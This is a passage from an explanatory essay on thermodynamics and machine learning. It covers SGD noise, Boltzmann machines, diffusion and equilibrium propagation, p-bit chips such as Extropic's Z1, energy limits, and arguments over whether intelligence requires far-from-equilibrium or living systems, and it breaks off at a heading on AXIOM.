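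SGD's noise only partly resembles thermal noise, which is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. The strength of SGD's noise depends on the current parameter values. If the second answer were 3 instead of 3.5, w = 3 would fit both examples exactly, so both gradients would be zero there and the jitter would stop. SGD's noise also varies by direction. It is strong in directions where the examples' gradients differ and nearly absent in the rest.

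In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* (2018), Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto proved that this uneven noise makes SGD minimize, on average, something other than the loss that engineers chose. They also showed that its most likely paths resemble closed loops rather than random jitter around a minimum. In thermal equilibrium, a system passes from state A to state B as often as from B to A, so nothing circulates, but uneven noise breaks this balance. In the deep networks they measured, the noise occupied as few as 1% of the available directions.

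Ordinary training is therefore already out of equilibrium in a statistical sense, so being out of equilibrium can't by itself be what gradient descent is missing. Critics who think intelligence needs a dissipative structure won't be satisfied, because the loops run through parameter space and do nothing to keep the computer or the model in existence.

Noise and finite steps can also push parameters in a definite direction. Liu Ziyin, Yizhou Xu and Isaac Chuang call such pushes entropic forces in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). To a good approximation, SGD with step size η follows the smooth downhill path of

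L + (η/4) × G

where L is the loss and G is the squared length of the gradient, averaged over batches. This has the same form as the free energy E − TS, with the step size in the role of temperature and −G/4 in the role of entropy.

A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v gives a simple example of the force. The output depends only on the product, so u = 1, v = 4 gives the same loss as u = v = 2. But for a given error, the squared gradient is proportional to u² + v², which is 17 in the first case and 8 in the second. As long as some error remains, SGD drifts towards the balanced pair. Ziyin and colleagues compare this balancing to the way heat spreads energy evenly over the moving parts of a gas, and they use it to explain why separately trained models come to represent data in similar ways. If they are right, some of the useful structure in neural networks has a thermodynamic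 explanation, and gradient descent produces it without any added mechanism.

### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine uses the Boltzmann distribution as a model of data. Its units each take the value +1 or −1. The energy of a combination of values, as Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, write it, is

E = −Σ J(i,j) × s(i) × s(j) − Σ h(i) × s(i)

where s(i) is the value of unit i, J(i,j) is the coupling between two units, and h(i) is a bias towards one value. The first sum runs over connected pairs. Low energy means high probability, so two units with a positive coupling tend to agree.

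Gibbs sampling draws examples from this distribution by updating the units in turn, without using gradients. Each unit's input a is its bias plus the sum of its neighbours' values, each multiplied by the coupling between them. The unit becomes +1 with probability σ(2a), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For two units with a coupling of 1 and no biases, a unit whose neighbour is +1 has a = 1, so it becomes +1 about 88% of the time.

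The machine learns its couplings by following the gradient of the log-probability of the data. For J(i,j), this gradient is the average of s(i) × s(j) in the data minus the same average in the machine's own samples. If two units agree in 70% of the data, their average product is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a machine with a coupling of 1 produces 0.76. The difference is negative, so training lowers the coupling to about 0.42, where the two averages match.

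Physical processes can supply the samples here, and a gradient sets the couplings. Training doesn't require backpropagation, because each coupling's update depends only on the two units it joins. Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut, estimates the second average from a short run of Gibbs sampling. Amico and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Extropic, consider it well suited to sampling hardware because it takes very little computation beyond the sampling.

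Boltzmann machines become harder to sample from as they fit their data better. A model that fits pictures of dogs and aeroplanes assigns low energy to both, with a high energy barrier between them because almost no picture is half dog and half aeroplane. The barrier rises as the fit improves, and the time Gibbs sampling needs to cross it grows exponentially with its height. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, call this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff and regard it as a basic flaw in earlier probabilistic computers.

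The learning rule also relies on statistical equilibrium, because without it these machines would lose the known gradient that makes them trainable. If the coupling from unit A to unit B differs from the coupling from B to A, the sampling circulates, as SGD does in Chaudhari and Soatto's analysis. Amico and colleagues note that the resulting distribution generally has no formula, and they think a workable learning rule for it is unlikely, so they keep the couplings symmetric.

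### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, get past the barrier in small steps. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) traces their inspiration to non-equilibrium thermodynamics.

If a pixel has the value 1, the training program might mix it with a random number ξ as 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × ξ. If ξ is −0.5, the result is 0.5. A neural network receives this value, the rest of the noisy picture and the noise level, and estimates ξ. An estimate of −0.2 has a squared error of 0.09. Backpropagation and SGD then adjust the network to reduce such errors over many pictures and all noise levels.

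To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often adding some fresh noise at each step. The best possible estimate of the noise, negated and suitably scaled, equals the gradient of the log-probability of noisy pictures. A denoising step therefore closely resembles a Langevin step that uses a learned gradient. The idea of reversing a noising process comes from thermodynamics, while gradients train the network and guide each step of generation.

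The mathematics does not fix how much of the work the network must do. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* attributes the usual combination of a large network and very simple sampling to the available hardware. It proposes a loop in which a probabilistic computer sends the noisy picture to a network on a GPU (the graphics chip that runs most AI). The network returns a probability for each site, and the probabilistic computer then does more elaborate sampling.

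Jelinčič and colleagues go further and replace the network at every denoising step with a Boltzmann machine. A strong link ties each step's output to its slightly noisier input, so outputs far from that input have high energy. This gives each machine a fairly simple energy landscape, but a chain of two to eight machines can produce complicated data. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) uses no separate denoising machines. In its simulations, a physical system with trained couplings starts from noise and turns it into something like handwritten digits through its own motion. Training adjusts the couplings to make the reversed noising paths as probable as possible.

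### Getting a gradient from a system at rest

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, replaces the backward pass with two measurements of a settled system. It also works on the one-parameter task, where the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. Give a unit with value s the energy

E = s²/2 − w × 2 × s

The unit settles where E is lowest, at s = 2w, which is the original network's output and equals 2 when w = 1. Adding an extra energy β(s − 6)², with β = 0.01, pulls the unit weakly towards the right answer, 6, and it settles at 2.078 instead. The slope of E with respect to w is −2s. The change in this slope between the two resting states, divided by β, is −15.7, while the exact gradient is −16. Comparing the resting states for β = 0.01 and β = −0.01 instead gives an estimate of −16.006.

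Equilibrium propagation perturbs only the network's output, rather than billions of parameters as evolution strategies do, and the disturbance spreads through the network by itself. One pair of settled states gives a slope for every parameter, because each connection's slope depends only on the units at its two ends.

Predictive coding, a related method, was developed by neuroscientists as a model of the brain and has close ties to the free energy principle. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and the energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors. With the input and the right answer held fixed, the activities settle to reduce this energy. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error on one side times the activity on the other, which is a gradient step on the same energy. Under certain conditions, this update equals the one from backpropagation.

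These methods have matched backpropagation in some tests on small images or small networks. In 2021, Axel Laborieux and colleagues used equilibrium propagation to train convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error rate was 11.7% with nudges of both signs, close to that of backpropagation, and 86% with nudges of one sign. A year later, Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke matched backpropagation on a version of the ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In 2024, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding performed as well as backpropagation on small convolutional networks but did worse than it as the networks got deeper. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reduced that problem in 2025 by rescaling the networks, and trained networks of up to 128 layers, though on simple classification tasks.

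More recent work applies the same ideas to generative models built in hardware. *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training* (2026) uses two-sided nudging on thermodynamic hardware. *Diffusion Models in Analog Circuits*, a 2026 conference talk, describes a network of resistors that adjust themselves by local rules to generate images.

These methods and chips have been tested only at scales many orders of magnitude smaller than the training of a large language model. Success at that scale would show that engineers can do without backpropagation, but not that they can do without gradient descent. Equilibrium propagation, for example, is useful because it approximates the gradient of the loss.

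### Probabilistic bits and the Z1 chip

A digital chip spends energy on keeping each bit at 0 or 1. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a small circuit that switches randomly between the two, and an input voltage sets how much of the time it spends in each. Jelinčič and colleagues measured one made of ordinary transistors. The probability of a high output followed the S-shaped curve used in Gibbs sampling, and the correlation between the circuit's present and earlier values decayed on a timescale of about 100 nanoseconds. Readings taken a little further apart than that are therefore practically independent samples (Extropic, 2025). If the input voltage carries the weighted sum of the neighbouring circuits' values, the circuit's random switching performs a Gibbs update.

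Extropic's Z1 chip, announced in summer 2026, has 269,568 p-bits and is less than 12 millimetres wide. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the chip uses less than a watt, each p-bit connects to 16 others, and early access will begin in 2027. The p-bits can be coloured black and white like a chessboard, with black ones connected only to white ones, so all the black p-bits can update at once, followed by all the white ones.

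Amico and colleagues estimate that one such double update of the whole chip uses 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Reading values out uses as much energy as 100 to 1,000 updates, and loading new couplings uses considerably more, so the chip saves energy only if it draws many samples before anyone reprograms it.

Larger machines of this type exist. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a project to overcome the single-chip limits that held back earlier probabilistic computers.

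Programming Z1 still relies on gradients. Amico and colleagues present a compiler that takes a program made of random steps and, for each step, finds couplings that make a group of p-bits imitate it. The compiler finds these couplings by following the gradient of a measure of the mismatch. A second round of training corrects errors that build up across steps, using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates a gradient from sampled runs. Their tests, which included a random walk, a simulated population and a model of financial markets, all ran in software.

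Extropic writes that deep learning succeeded because it let people search a space of programs by gradient descent. The company wants to extend this approach to devices that behave randomly.

### Z1T, a language model for p-bits

Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) introduced a family of transformer-like models for Z1. A standard transformer multiplies by dense matrices, in which every output depends on every input. A dense layer that turns 12,288 numbers into 12,288 others has about 151 million weights. In Z1T, each output node has only four incoming edges, so a layer of the same size has 49,152 weights. Each weight has four bits, so it can take at most 16 values.

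Extropic averages many p-bit values to get ordinary lists of numbers, so the p-bits' flickering doesn't itself generate the text. A p-bit with input a has an average value of tanh(a), a smooth function that engineers have long used in neural networks. For a = 1 the average is 0.76, and 100 independent samples give an estimate to within about 0.06. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples. In this design, random variation is an error to average away, so Z1T isn't evidence that language models benefit from randomness.

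Z1 shares its board with an FPGA, a conventional programmable chip that performs the operations p-bits can't. Extropic estimates that together they use less than a hundredth of the energy GPUs would when the model generates text. MindStudio's *Extropic Z1*, a second-hand review by a software vendor, puts the FPGA's share of the system's energy at over 95% and says the sparse models need about ten times as much computation as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to match its quality. If that share is right, better p-bits would hardly lower the total, and most further savings would have to come from the FPGA.

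Extropic also trained models of many sizes and degrees of sparsity and found that they follow a scaling law parallel to that of ordinary transformers, with the number of connections as an extra variable. This is encouraging for the hardware because it suggests that sparse models improve predictably with computation. It provides little evidence about the role of physics, since digital computers can produce the same curve.

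Z1T was almost certainly trained with ordinary gradient-based methods on digital chips. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a version of the first open model converted to run on Apple computers, describes the original as a checkpoint made with JAX, a library that computes gradients automatically, and Equinox, a toolkit for building neural networks on top of JAX. MindStudio adds that the public training code runs on ordinary GPUs. Z1's noise therefore seems to have played no part in the learning.

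The open model, Z1T-0, has only four layers and about 1.24 billion parameters, roughly 99% of which are in the two tables that convert between pieces of text and lists of numbers. mlx-community calls it a research artifact and describes its output as short and repetitive. The converted version runs on an ordinary Apple computer, without thermodynamic hardware, and picks the same words as the original.

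### Machines that don't wait for equilibrium

Normal Computing, another start-up, began with analog circuits for linear algebra. A physical system with the energy 4x²/2 − 8x settles on average at x = 2, which solves 4x = 8. The variance of its thermal jitter is proportional to 1/4, the inverse of 4. A device with many coupled variables can solve a system of linear equations and invert a matrix in the same way. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes the early design and suggests that small changes could extend it to diffusion models. The prototype had eight cells on a circuit board.

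Its successor, CN101, is a digital chip that uses randomness in its calculations. Coles (2026), in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and that six chips together generated CIFAR-10 images. The images differed from those of an ordinary floating-point calculation by a pixel error of about 0.06. The image model runs a ten-layer network ten times in succession, for a hundred layers in all. The chips let all the layers settle together, which took 62 times fewer cycles than running them one after another would have taken.

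Normal deliberately keeps its hardware out of equilibrium. A system that has to equilibrate may take unpredictably long, as the double well shows, whereas engineers can design a driven system to finish on schedule. Coles treats the path of the physical state as the calculation. The engineering benefit of being out of equilibrium here is speed. Coles also criticizes p-bits for requiring users to train new models, and wants Normal's hardware to run the models people already use, which developers train mainly by gradient descent.

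Oscillators can also be used to generate images. Each one has a phase, its position in a repeating cycle, and connected oscillators pull each other's phases together or push them apart. If they all have the same natural frequency and influence each other equally in both directions, their phases follow the gradient of an energy downhill, so the hardware physically performs gradient descent. In July, Shepherd (2026) reported on an image generator of this general type in *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. The efficiency comparison was with image generators based on Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model.

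### The Landauer limit and energy per unit of intelligence

In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt could power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything along the way.

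If the estimate for Z1 is right, each p-bit update uses about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or around 400,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) puts the energy gap between current AI and the thermodynamic limit at nine orders of magnitude. Its design would in theory reduce energy use by a factor of about 10 million. A small digital interface with 2,560 parameters controls the analog part.

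Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, combines energy and performance in a single measure:

Φ = P / I

Φ is P divided by I, where P is the power a system uses and I is its score on a set of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. Two machines that both score 0.8 are equally intelligent, but if one uses 1,000 watts (Φ = 1,250) and the other uses 10 watts (Φ = 12.5), the second is a hundred times as efficient.

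To turn this into a physical bound, Perrier assumes that a system's score can be at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs, because planning and comparing alternatives involve merging or overwriting memory. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for such operations, so intelligence would also require a minimum amount of energy. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the assumption holds. Even if it always holds, it gives no advantage to special hardware, because digital AI already meets the requirement by running on GPUs, which dissipate far more than the minimum.

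### Cheaper computation or new abilities?

The energy figures differ in what stands behind them.

| Source | Task | Saving in energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinčič and colleagues | Tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing | About 10,000-fold | Measured p-bit circuit, simulated computer |
| Jelinčič and colleagues | CIFAR-10, with a neural network helping | About tenfold | Comparison with a pure neural network |
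| Extropic | Text from Z1T models | More than 100-fold | Estimate for Z1 with an FPGA |
| Shepherd | Image generation with oscillators | 1,000-fold | The engineers' statement of what is possible |
| *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* | Image generation | About 10 million-fold | Theory |

In the table's first row, the simulated p-bit computer handled pictures of clothing alone. In the second, it worked with a neural network on CIFAR-10, a harder set of images, and together they matched a network ten times the size of the one they used. Most of the energy advantage disappeared because the neural network used most of the energy. Any system that leaves part of its work to conventional chips faces the same limit. If a tenth of the original energy use stays on a GPU, the total saving can't exceed tenfold, however efficient the rest becomes.

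None of these results shows an ability that digital systems lack. Jelinčič and colleagues aimed to match the picture quality of GPU models, Coles judged CN101 by how closely it reproduced a digital calculation, and Amico and colleagues ran all their demonstrations in software. Those software demonstrations weigh against any claim that thermodynamic hardware is necessary in principle. If a GPU can simulate the device well enough to train its models and predict its output, then a digital computer can do whatever the models can do, though less efficiently.

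Thermodynamic hardware could still prove necessary in practice. Extropic argues that land and electricity will limit digital AI and that progress will level off without a different kind of hardware. In the same announcement, Extropic credits current digital models with mathematical ability at the level of a Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, so the limit it describes is a forecast. The savings in the table are for running trained models and wouldn't directly reduce the electricity used in training, although Amico and colleagues note that their training could run with the hardware in the loop.

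Supporters can fairly answer that the comparison with GPUs is uneven. Transformers suit GPUs because their designers built them for GPUs, and Jelinčič and colleagues suggest that AI might have developed differently and more efficiently if other hardware had been common. New chips are also hard to test fairly. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, observes that start-ups have to develop components in isolation, and has committed £50 million to a laboratory where they can test them. This explains why thermodynamic hardware has not been tested at scale. Extropic plans to build a cluster of a billion p-bits in 2027, which would allow a direct comparison with GPUs on larger tasks using the same amount of energy.

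## Whether intelligence must belong to a far-from-equilibrium or living system

If a digital computer can simulate a thermodynamic chip, the chip isn't necessary for tasks the simulation can do. Some researchers answer that simulation is not enough, because intelligence belongs only to certain kinds of physical process. Physicists who take this view usually start from the flow of energy, and biologists start from life.

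### The argument from energy flow

The physical argument goes as follows:

1. Order that can grow and respond to its surroundings arises only where a flow of energy keeps a system far from equilibrium.
2. Such a flow can gradually fit a system to its surroundings.
3. Intelligence is a highly refined form of this fitted order.
4. Therefore, only systems far from equilibrium can be intelligent.

The wording of premise 1 matters because order alone doesn't require a flow of energy. A salt crystal is very orderly, but it forms as its ingredients settle towards equilibrium and then stays as it is.

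The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied dissipative structures, a kind of order that needs a flow of energy or matter to persist. One example is the rolling cells in a pan of heated oil. The cells form only when the bottom is hot enough for the warm, lighter oil there to overcome friction and rise, and they disappear soon after the heating stops.

The physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation offers a mechanism for premise 2. It starts from an equation that compares the probability of a path through a system's possible arrangements with the probability of the same path in reverse:

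P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(ΔQ / kT)

Here ΔQ is the heat released along the path, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

Suppose a system has many arrangements of equal energy, separated by barriers. Random jolts alone would carry it back and forth between them. A periodic drive, such as light or shaking, raises the energy of some arrangements at certain moments, which makes it easier for the system to leave them. The system absorbs work from the drive, crosses a barrier, and gives off the energy as heat. To go back the same way, it would have to recover that heat from its surroundings, which is very unlikely, so it tends to keep the changes it made while absorbing work. England argues that after many such changes the system will look well adapted to the drive.

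*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that this kind of adaptation doesn't require natural selection. If the system also copies itself, arrangements that take in energy better can pass on that advantage. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) states that the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts become the same for self-replicators, and that the most striking examples of adaptation come from biology.

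*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* points out that the equation compares a path only with its own reversal, so it doesn't show that a path which absorbs a lot of work is more likely than a different path from the same starting point. Kachman, Owen and England found elevated work absorption in a simulated toy chemistry, which shows that the effect can occur but not that premise 2 is a general law. Absorbing energy well also doesn't make a system intelligent, since a black roof absorbs sunlight well.

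### A force towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a more direct link between entropy and intelligent behaviour. An ordinary entropic force pushes a system towards states that have more microscopic arrangements. Theirs pushes it towards states from which more futures are possible:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c × ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀

S_c = −k × Σ P(path) × ln P(path)

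X₀ is the present state, τ is how far ahead the paths run, and T_c sets the strength of the force. S_c is the entropy of the possible paths from a given state. The sum becomes an integral when the paths vary continuously. The symbol ∇ means the slope, so the force points in the direction where S_c rises fastest.

For example, a token might sit on a row of five squares and move one square left or right at random at each step. From the middle square, two steps can follow four equally likely paths, so the entropy S_c is ln 4, or 1.39, with k set to 1. From an end square, the token has only one possible first move, so there are two paths and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. From the squares in between, it is 1.04. The force pushes the token towards the middle, where the entropy is highest.

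Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, the force moved a particle to the centre of its box. In the second, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, since an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc inside. In the fourth, two discs pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. They modelled the last two simulations on tests of tool use and cooperation in animals.

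As Ball (2013) noted, there was no real reason for the particles to obey this force, which Wissner-Gross and Freer simply imposed. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should be zero in the simulations. The random noise was equally strong everywhere, and the entropy of the paths is the sum of the entropies of their random steps, so the total should be the same from every starting point. There is a force on the token only because it has fewer moves at the ends of the row. If a token on an end square could stay or move inward with equal probability, every square would have four equally likely paths and the force would vanish. Kappen allows that unobserved variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or the pole.

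Even if the calculation can be repaired, it gives no reason to exclude computers. Wissner-Gross and Freer produced the behaviour in software. They also suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world, which a digital computer can do.

### Two physical measures from 2026

Recent physical definitions of intelligence also leave room for digital machines. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan defines it as

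χ = W / I

W is the goal-directed work that a system causes in its environment. I is the amount of information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the system processes irreversibly, for instance by erasing it. To calculate W, Fagan subtracts what would have happened if the system had stayed passive, so W includes an avalanche that an agent sets off with a small push but not one it merely watches. A fully reversible system has I = 0 and no meaningful score, so the definition requires some dissipation. But Fagan says an agent could store information as electric charge in a silicon GPU as well as in the chemistry of living tissue.

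Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, measures how far a system raises the probability of outcomes that are rare but valid:

I = (p − δ) / δ

Here δ is the probability of such an outcome if the system does not act, and p is the probability if it does. Suppose a random process produces a working program once in 1,000 attempts and a system succeeds in half of its attempts. The system's score is (0.5 − 0.001) / 0.001 = 499. Passive matter scores zero. Simple controllers score slightly higher, and the scale continues through GPT-5 and human writers to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts individual molecules.

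Chattopadhyay also proves that a high score requires an accurate internal simulation. Suppose a system can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1,000, and its simulation identifies only a tenth of the rare valid outcomes, weighted by probability. Its score can't exceed 999 × 0.1, or about 100. The theorem doesn't restrict what the simulation runs on. The score also depends on what the person measuring it counts as valid and as passive.

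### A hurricane, a bacterium and a GPU

| | Hurricane | Bacterium | GPU running a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An energy flow keeps it far from equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It steers events towards a goal | No | Yes | Yes, but people set the goal |
| It builds and repairs itself | No | Yes | No |

A running GPU continuously turns electricity into heat, and its calculations stop when the power is cut. The physical argument excludes a computer that is switched off and a file of parameters on a disk, but nobody claims that either is thinking. It gives no reason to doubt that a network trained by gradient descent could be intelligent while it runs.

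A defender could say that the energy flow itself creates a hurricane's structure, whereas engineers designed the GPU. This distinction holds for the chip but less so for the network, whose parameters start out random and get their structure from a training process that consumes large amounts of electricity. The loss function steers this process from outside, but in England's account the drive also comes from outside.

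Because hurricanes also meet the energy condition, Djordjevic concludes that a thermodynamic measure has to count only useful structure, meaning information that helps a system predict or control what matters for its survival or its goal. In a small worked example, agents see two random bits, and only the first determines the right action. One agent learns to store the first bit and another the second. Over eight rounds, each must dissipate at least 16 kT ln 2, but the first agent is always right and the second does no better than chance. A third agent that stores both bits is also always right, but must dissipate at least 24 kT ln 2.

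More dissipation therefore doesn't mean more intelligence. Djordjevic also cites a result by Susanne Still and colleagues, who showed that a driven system must dissipate at least a certain amount of work for any memory that doesn't help it predict. So good prediction can reduce dissipation.

Djordjevic's measure needs a standard of what matters, which for an artificial system can be an external goal. Critics who start from biology think the standard has to come from the system itself.

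### The argument from life

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that the way organisms make themselves separates them from every algorithm. The argument has five premises:

1. Organisms constantly build and maintain themselves, and they die if they stop.
2. They therefore have a goal of their own, to stay alive, and some things are good or bad for them.
3. Only a system for which things are good or bad can tell what is relevant in a world where problems don't come ready defined.
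4. General intelligence requires this ability.
5. Algorithms do not build themselves, and people supply their goals and define their problems.

Jaeger concludes that algorithms can only mimic general intelligence, however large they get.

The self-production in premise 1 is called autopoiesis. An autopoietic system maintains itself by continually making and assembling its own parts. A cell's metabolism, for example, makes proteins and the fats for its membrane. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical conditions, which the membrane and the proteins in it maintain by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. Each part of the process depends on the others, and the whole has to stay far from equilibrium. A hurricane also depends on a flow of energy, but it does not make parts that maintain one another.

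Jaeger adds that cells do not separate hardware from software. DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, but how a protein folds also depends on conditions in the whole cell that the DNA does not specify. Engineers keep hardware and software separate in computers, so that one machine can run any program and one program can run on many machines. Giving a computer a robot body would not remove this difference, because people would still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

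The ability in premise 3 is relevance realization, which means picking out what matters in a situation without first examining everything that might matter. Jaeger argues that algorithms can't do this in general. A program can search for relevant facts only within a defined set of possibilities. Choosing that set takes a judgement about relevance, which would need another search, and so on without end. Jaeger says that algorithms avoid the problem only because they exist in a "small world", where every problem comes with a defined start, goal and set of possibilities, while organisms live in a "large world", where most problems aren't defined this way.

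Jaeger's own example makes premise 3 look doubtful. A bacterium solves the problem of relevance when it uses evolved mechanisms to tell food from poison, without any search. A trained network doesn't search every possibility either, because training has already determined which features of an input affect its output. If evolved mechanisms end the regress for a bacterium, trained ones could do the same for a network.

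Jaeger would answer that nothing is relevant *to* a network, because it is not alive and can't need anything. That may be true, but something can still be relevant to a task the network is doing. Doctors can identify the symptom that matters to a patient even when their own health isn't at stake. Premise 3 requires an argument that a system must have something at stake before it can identify what is relevant to a task, and Jaeger mostly assumes this.

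### Mortal computers and unrepeatable noise

Nothing is lost when someone switches off a program. As Jaeger points out, people can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. By contrast, in 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", in which software would depend so closely on the quirks of one piece of hardware that nobody could copy it to another. What the machine had learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

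Hinton proposed mortal computers to save energy and make hardware cheaper, not to give machines a stake in their own survival. A mortal computer could be destroyed for good, but it does not maintain itself as an organism does. It could also learn by gradient descent, for example as an analog chip that uses equilibrium propagation to adjust to its own flaws.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, argue that today's language models are already partly mortal. Their argument begins with rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and a deep network can amplify the tiny differences until the model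 picks a different word. The same prompt can then produce different answers even at settings meant to prevent this.

Karelin and colleagues argue that an unrepeatable process is mortal in a general sense, because nobody can bring it back exactly as it was. They suggest that this may help models act meaningfully, and compare it to 1990s robot experiments in which noise during simulated training made the evolved behaviour more robust. But that sort of noise can come from an ordinary random-number generator, which a programmer can restart to get the same sequence.

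They also propose a test. A system fails if removing its randomness doesn't affect its behaviour, because the randomness then had no constructive role. They acknowledge that deterministic versions of the calculations exist and are usually slower, but they report no experiment in which a model lost any ability by using them. Without such an experiment, there is no evidence that language models pass. Even if no conversation can be repeated, the model's parameters remain on a disk, and anyone with a copy can start another conversation.

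### The functionalist reply and the reply from performance

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a belief or a goal because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. On this view, intelligence doesn't depend on what a system is made of, just as a sum is the same whether it is done on an abacus or a chip.

Jaeger replies that a simulation of an organism is not an organism, just as a simulated storm, in the well-known example, makes nobody wet. He says that people who think otherwise mistake a model of nature for nature. A functionalist can accept this and still say that thinking is more like addition than like a storm, because simulating addition produces a real sum. Jaeger argues mainly against pancomputationalism, the view that every natural process is a computation, and functionalism doesn't require that view.

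Jaeger and the functionalists are closer than they seem, since Jaeger also says that life differs from other matter in its organization, not its material. An artificial system made of other materials might therefore qualify as living if it had the right organization. Jaeger considers this a distant prospect and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

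One reply to the biological argument, based on performance, is that language models already do what it says they can't. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence has seven parts. Jaeger thinks algorithms can handle three of them: reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Language models' mathematical achievements are weak evidence against Jaeger, who lists long proofs among the tasks at which algorithms outperform people.

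Vague requests are a better test. A language model asked to fix a confusing report must first identify what is wrong with it, and current models often do this well. Jaeger's prediction that algorithms can't compete with people on common sense and ill-defined problems therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

Critics can answer that a model can perform well without being an agent. In Jaeger's terms, the model still acts on behalf of whoever asked it, and would have no reason to do anything if nobody had. Barandiaran and Almendros also distinguish performance from agency. This answer supports the claim that models have no goals of their own, but not the claim that they can't handle ill-defined tasks.

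Whether a system without goals of its own can be generally intelligent then depends on the definition. The disagreement would become testable if a critic named a task that only a system with its own survival at stake could do, and other systems kept failing at it.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle tries to explain perception and action in terms of staying alive. An organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions. A fish out of water is in a state that is very improbable for a fish, so a fish that stays alive mostly avoids observations that would be surprising for its kind. According to the principle, organisms do this by keeping down a quantity called variational free energy:

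F = Σ q(z) × ln[q(z) / p(z, y)]

Here y is an observation, z is a possible cause of it, and the sum runs over all possible causes. q(z) is the probability the system assigns to that cause, and p(z, y) is the probability of the cause and the observation together under its internal model.

Suppose a cup is equally likely to be hot or cold, and the model gives steam a probability of 80% if the cup is hot and 20% if it is cold. The system observes steam. The joint probabilities are 0.4 for a hot cup with steam and 0.1 for a cold one. If the system still assigns hot and cold equal probability, F is 0.92. If it raises the probability of "hot" to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 0.69. F can't go lower for this observation, because it is never less than the surprise, −ln p(y), and the model gives steam an overall probability of 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. An organism can also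 act to bring about observations that its model makes likely, which is called active inference.

Variational free energy, F, has the same form as physical free energy, E − TS. If −ln p(z, y) is treated as the energy and T is set to 1, F is the average energy minus the entropy of the beliefs. But variational free energy is measured in nats and depends on a model's probabilities, whereas physical free energy is measured in joules and is the energy available to do work. A computer can reduce the variational free energy of its beliefs however much electricity it wastes. Minimizing variational free energy therefore doesn't show that a system is alive.

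Gradient descent can also minimize expected free energy. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) describes an agent that plans by gradient descent through a model built on neural features. In its tenth attempt at each task, the agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a pole on a cart upright for 89%, longer than any of four reinforcement-learning baselines did. When the reward for gaining information was removed from the planning objective, the agent failed to reach the goal on three of the four tasks, although random actions can reach it.

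### AXIOM

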